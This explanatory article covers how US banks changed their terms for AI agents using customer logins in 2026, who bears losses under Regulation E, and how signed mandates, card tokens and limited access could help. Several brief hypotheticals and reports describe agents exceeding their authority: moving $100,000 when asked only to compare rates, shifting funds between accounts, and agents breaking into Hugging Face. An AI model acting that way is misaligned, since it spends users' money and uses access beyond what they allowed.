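Some of the coverage mentions an agent that moves $100,000 somewhere its user never intended. This is a hypothetical case, not a reported loss. Scripps News' *Interactive* calls it an "example", introduces it with "imagine", and credits it to T.J. Marlin, chief executive of Guardrail Technologies.

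### What the banks changed

The banks responded differently. The table combines details from National Law Review, The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* and EURweb's *Major Banks Warn About AI Access to Customer Accounts*.

| Bank | What outside agents may do | What the bank tells customers about mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Read data through approved connections, but not log in as the customer | It will treat the agent's instructions as the customer's own |
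| Citi | The same | Customers are responsible for what their agents do |
| Bank of America | Limited access while it works out who is liable | Customers may be responsible if they share their login |
| Wells Fargo | Log in, unless the bank decides to block them | Customers use agents "at your own risk" |
| PNC | No transactions from December unless the bank specifically permits them | Customers are responsible |
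| Ally | No ban reported | Customers are responsible for AI services they authorise |

Reports differ on when Chase's new terms began. National Law Review gives 1 January 2027, while More, in *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable*, gives 27 October 2026. Ally e-mailed its warning in November. It told customers that AI services could misunderstand instructions or take unintended actions, according to Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026), which relays a Business Insider report.

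Wells Fargo's summary of its new terms, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), is milder than most of the news reports. It says that the bank "may" treat an agent's requests as if they came directly from the customer. The full terms, which took effect on 24 November, go further. According to National Law Review, they treat every transaction that an agent starts as authorised by the customer, and they disclaim any duty to monitor agents.

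Citi's change covers only other companies' agents. Customers who use the bank's own AI tools take on no extra liability, according to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*.

### Four mistakes under Regulation E

Regulation E, the US rule that implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, covers most electronic payments from consumers' accounts but not from business accounts.

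Under the rule, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the customer started it without actual authority and the customer got no benefit from it. But if the customer gave that person the means of access to her account, the transfer doesn't count as unauthorised unless she had already told the bank that the person could no longer make transfers. A username and password are a means of access, and the May version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) also defines them that way.

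Under the official commentary on the rule, a customer who lets a relative or colleague make transfers bears the whole loss if that person goes beyond what the customer allowed.

Suppose a customer in Chicago has $130,000 in her account and gives an agent her login. The agent makes an ordinary electronic transfer, not a wire.

| What happens | Likely result under Regulation E |
|---|---|
| The agent follows her instructions and pays her roofer $10,000, but the roof still leaks | She authorised the payment, so her dispute is with the roofer |
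| The agent misreads the bill and pays the roofer $100,000 | She probably bears the loss, as she would if a relative had done it |
| She asks the agent only to compare savings rates, and it sends $100,000 to a stranger's investment scheme | Unclear, because she gave it her login but no permission to transfer anything |
| A fraudster sends a false roofing bill, and the agent pays him $100,000 | She probably bears the loss, because the agent made the transfer with a login she gave it |

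If a customer's agent misreads a roofer's bill and overpays by $90,000, the customer can still ask the roofer to return the excess. Regulation E also lets customers dispute an incorrect transfer, but here the bank sent exactly the amount in the instruction.

Her argument is strongest in the third case, because the commentary describes somebody who had permission to make transfers and exceeded it, whereas she gave permission only to look. The bank can reply that the rule's exception applies to anyone she gave her login to, whatever the purpose. The result also depends on where the money went. Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* gives a hypothetical example of an agent that has to buy something with a card that has no credit left, and moves money from another of the user's accounts to pay for it. If she receives the goods, or the money is still in an account in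 her name, the bank can argue that she benefited, so the transfer wasn't unauthorised.

The rule is also hard to apply to an agent, because Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and software is neither. If a company runs the agent on its own servers, a court could treat the company as the person who received the login. If the customer runs the agent on her own computer, as Lobstar Wilde's owner could with OpenClaw, there may be no other person involved, and a court could treat the transfer as hers. No court appears to have decided either point.

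The customer is better protected if a fraudster tricks her into typing her password into a fake assistant. He obtained the password by fraud, so the commentary treats his transfers as unauthorised. The same probably applies if a thief steals her password from the company that runs a genuine agent, because she never gave it to the thief. A customer who has lost $100,000 therefore needs to find out who started the transfer. The only evidence may be the agent's records, which are held by the company that runs it.

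### How much she can lose, and how long the bank has

If a thief uses a customer's stolen login, her share of the loss depends on how quickly she reports the theft. She bears at most $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of learning about it, and at most $500 if she takes longer. If she hasn't reported it 60 days after the bank sent the statement showing the thief's first transfer, she can also lose everything the thief takes after that, provided the bank shows that an earlier report would have prevented it. Carelessness doesn't raise these limits, so the bank can't charge her more for trusting a company with poor security.

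Once she reports the error, the bank normally has ten business days to investigate. It can take up to 45 days if it credits her account in the meantime, though it may hold back $50. If she reports a missing $100,000 on Monday 1 March 2027, the bank must finish investigating or provisionally credit her account by 15 March, and must finish by 15 April. The 45-day limit rises to 90 days for some transactions, including those on new accounts. The bank also has the burden of proving that the transfer was authorised, which is harder if its records can't distinguish the customer from her agent.

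Regulation E's protections may not help with a payment as large as $100,000, because people often send such sums by wire and the regulation generally exempts wires. State commercial law applies instead. If the bank followed a reasonable security procedure that the customer had agreed to, it can usually make her bear the loss. She can avoid this by proving that the order didn't come from anyone she had trusted with access, but she can't prove that if she gave the agent her password.

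### Why the new terms change less than they seem to

Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, a consumer cannot sign away the rights the Act gives her. Even if a bank's terms say "all agent transactions are authorised", she owes no more than the legal limit when a thief steals her login from the agent's company. Wells Fargo's May agreement makes customers responsible for transactions by people they have let into their accounts, "including those you did not want or intend", but adds the exception "unless prohibited by applicable law".

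When an agent misreads a bill, the bank would probably win even without the new terms. The terms could matter most in unclear cases, such as when an agent with view-only permission makes a transfer. Even then, a judge would have to interpret the law before giving the contract any weight. But many customers will read the warning and never make a claim.

A customer with a dispute may not be able to take it to a judge, because Wells Fargo's May agreement sends most disputes to binding arbitration and rules out class actions. Arbitrators' decisions don't set precedents for other customers, so the law could stay unclear for years.

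Some banks and their critics overstate how far sharing a password makes later transactions authorized. A person in the banking industry claimed that transactions "cannot be deemed unauthorized" if the customer shared her login, according to Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026). The claim is roughly right when a genuine agent makes a mistake, but wrong when a fake agent tricked her or when she has already told the bank to stop accepting the agent's transfers.

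That notice is the most useful protection she has. Suppose she tells the bank at 9 a.m. that the agent may no longer make transfers, and the agent sends $100,000 at noon. Under Regulation E, the transfer no longer counts as authorised just because she once shared her login. Wells Fargo's May terms give the bank a "reasonable opportunity" to act on a similar notice about a human delegate, unless the law provides otherwise. Regulation E mentions no such delay. She should also change her password, since the notice doesn't stop the agent from logging in.

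National Law Review advises banks to make sure they can act on these notices. Staff should record the agent's name and provider, and the bank should be able to replace the customer's login and cancel the devices registered to her account.

### Buying a pair of boots with a signed mandate

A signed mandate records, with a cryptographic signature, what a customer allowed an agent to buy or pay, whereas a password shows the bank only that someone knew it. Google published a design for such mandates, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025.

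Suppose a mother asks her agent to buy red rain boots, size 6, for no more than $60 including delivery, by Friday. The agent writes this down as an "intent mandate" with an expiry date. She reads it on her phone and signs it with her fingerprint. Her phone calculates the signature from the text and a secret key that never leaves the phone. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one character of the text has changed.

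The agent finds a pair for $54. The shop puts the boots, the price and the delivery terms into a cart and signs it, which commits the shop to selling at that price. If the mother is available, she sees the cart and signs it too, creating a "cart mandate". If she is asleep, the agent can buy the boots under the intent mandate alone, as long as the cart meets that mandate's conditions. A shop that isn't sure what she wants can require her to come back and answer a question first.

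The shop checks that the signatures are valid, that the mandate hasn't expired and that $54 is within the limit. A third record, the "payment mandate", shows the card network and her bank that an agent took part and whether she was present. The bank can use this information in its usual fraud checks. Somebody also has to record that the mandate has been used, or the agent could buy boots from ten shops for $54 each.

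The boots arrive, and they are a women's size 6. She wanted a child's size 6.

The records show that her phone signed a request for size 6, that nobody altered it, and that the shop sold what the cart described. They don't show that she meant a child's size, because neither she nor the agent wrote that down. If she had signed the cart, the shop could point out that the cart was marked "women's". If she had signed only the intent mandate, both readings of "size 6" would fit it. The agent's record of their conversation might settle the matter, for instance if she had mentioned her daughter.

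| If the dispute is about | What the signed records show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| A price of $95 | The agent broke the $60 limit, and the shop should have refused | Who bears the loss |
| The wrong kind of boots | The text she approved | What she meant, and whether she read it carefully |
| A purchase she denies making | Her phone signed it | Whether someone else unlocked the phone |
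| A dishonest shop | What the shop promised | Whether it ever intended to send the boots |

A mandate is therefore good evidence when an agent exceeds a limit the customer set as a number or a date. It is much weaker evidence when the agent misunderstands the customer, since the same agent usually drafts the text she signs. The law, the card network's rules and the contracts between the parties, rather than AP2, still determine who pays.

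### What Visa and Mastercard add

In April 2025, Visa and Mastercard announced schemes for purchases by AI agents, Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay. The agent gets a token in place of the card number, and the network ties the token to that agent. The customer can set limits on the token and cancel it without replacing her card. A thief could log in to her savings account with her bank password, but not with the token.

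In October 2025 Visa introduced the Trusted Agent Protocol, under which agents sign their requests to a shop's website so that the shop can distinguish Visa-approved agents from unknown bots. The protocol does not stop an approved agent from buying the wrong item.

The customer can still request a chargeback, but a shop that holds her signed cart has good evidence against a claim that she never agreed to the sale. Federal law limits her liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50. However, use doesn't count as unauthorised if the person who used the card had actual, implied or apparent authority, and an agent to which she gave her card details may well have had that authority. Regulation E covers debit cards.

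Shops are also writing their own rules. Target's customer agreement now treats purchases by an agent as authorised by the customer, Black Enterprise reports. A mandate is no use at a shop that won't accept the agent, and National Law Review reports that Amazon has technically blocked Muse and that Delta and Yelp have also shut agents out.

### Reading, asking or spending alone

A customer who gives an agent her password lets it do everything she can do. Three narrower kinds of access would cover most of what people want from an agent.

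With read-only access, the agent can see balances and transactions but can't move money. Chase and Citi already allow this through companies such as Plaid, which pass account data to other firms with the customer's permission. Schwab is building its own connection over the Model Context Protocol, the standard that Duco's agent uses. IBTimes UK points out that the protocol doesn't make a connection read-only by itself, so Schwab has to restrict what the agent may do. Read-only access also wouldn't have stopped the agent that phoned a bank to complain. Call centres sometimes identify customers by asking about recent transactions, and an agent that can read the account can look up the answers. Banks that allow read-only access should stop relying on those questions.

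If each payment needs approval, the agent prepares the transfer and the customer confirms it in the bank's app. Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, wants a human to approve any money leaving an account. Approval would stop the $100,000 payment to the roofer if the customer read the amount, but it might not stop the payment on the false bill, because the bill would look right to her too.

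Approving every small payment is a poor use of a customer's time. Suppose her agent makes 30 payments a month averaging $150, and one in 1,000 is wrong. Over a year she can expect to lose $54. If each approval takes a minute and she catches 80% of the errors, she spends six hours a year to save $43. If she values her time at $20 an hour, only payments above about $420 are worth approving herself.

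With delegated spending, the agent pays from a separate pot of money without asking the customer each time. The broker Robinhood offers such accounts, with isolated funds, limits and a kill switch, but the customer bears the risk, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. If she puts $500 in the pot, a faulty agent can lose at most $500, unless the pot refills automatically from her main account.

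A customer could combine all three by letting the agent read everything, spend up to $500 by itself and ask about anything larger. Banks already let customers give other people limited access. Wells Fargo's May agreement lets a customer appoint a delegate who can only view an account, or one who can also make specified transactions. Each delegate has a separate username. An agent with its own login and limits would be easier to identify, restrict and remove than one that uses its owner's password.

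### Who should carry the loss

JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, says customers who use outside agents should understand that "there's a liability transfer". Banks have a reasonable security argument for keeping these agents out, since they didn't choose the agent, can't test it and often can't see it. They also have a commercial reason. The chief economist of the investment firm Apollo estimates, according to The Paypers, that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. An agent could move a customer's idle money to an account that pays 3% or more. Paying 3% on those deposits would cost the three banks about $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined annual earnings.

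Supporters of agents agree with the banks more than the public argument suggests. David Sacks, whom CBS News calls the White House AI czar, objected to treating agents that have a user's permission as cyberattacks, and he wants banks to support them. But he also called read-only access a sensible interim step and full access with a customer's login "a different risk category", according to The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026). He cited American Express as a better model because Muse users can connect their cards through an authorised link, which they can later limit or revoke.

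Google and Anthropic have introduced read-only tools for viewing spending, TechRadar reports. Meta is developing Poppy, a protocol that would notify a company when a personal agent is acting for a customer. This would help banks recognise legitimate agents, but fraudsters could use software that doesn't follow the protocol.

Consumer advocates have been less prominent in the dispute. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, said in July that "very few deployers of AI know how to test that AI well", according to Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026). She was speaking after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and wasn't discussing the banks' terms, but her remark counts against making customers bear every loss. If companies can't test their agents well, a customer is even less likely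 to know whether her own agent will misread a bill.

Making customers pay for their agents' mistakes gives them a reason to choose agents carefully and keep the limits low. But it gives the developer, who can fix the fault for every user at once, much less reason to act. If an agent misreads one bill in 10,000 and pays a million bills a month, 100 customers a month are affected by a fault they couldn't have found by trying the agent first. The developer's own terms, not the banks', determine what it owes those customers.

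US officials believe the law may need to clarify how customers authorise software to make payments and who is liable when something goes wrong, according to The Paypers. The closest rule under review is the CFPB's open banking rule, which would require banks to share account data with companies that a customer authorises. A court blocked enforcement of the 2024 version, and in August 2026 the CFPB sent a revised proposal to the White House for review. The open questions include whether banks may charge for access and who counts as a customer's authorised representative. The answers could determine whether agents get an approved way into bank accounts, but they would not settle who pays when an agent misreads the roofer's bill.
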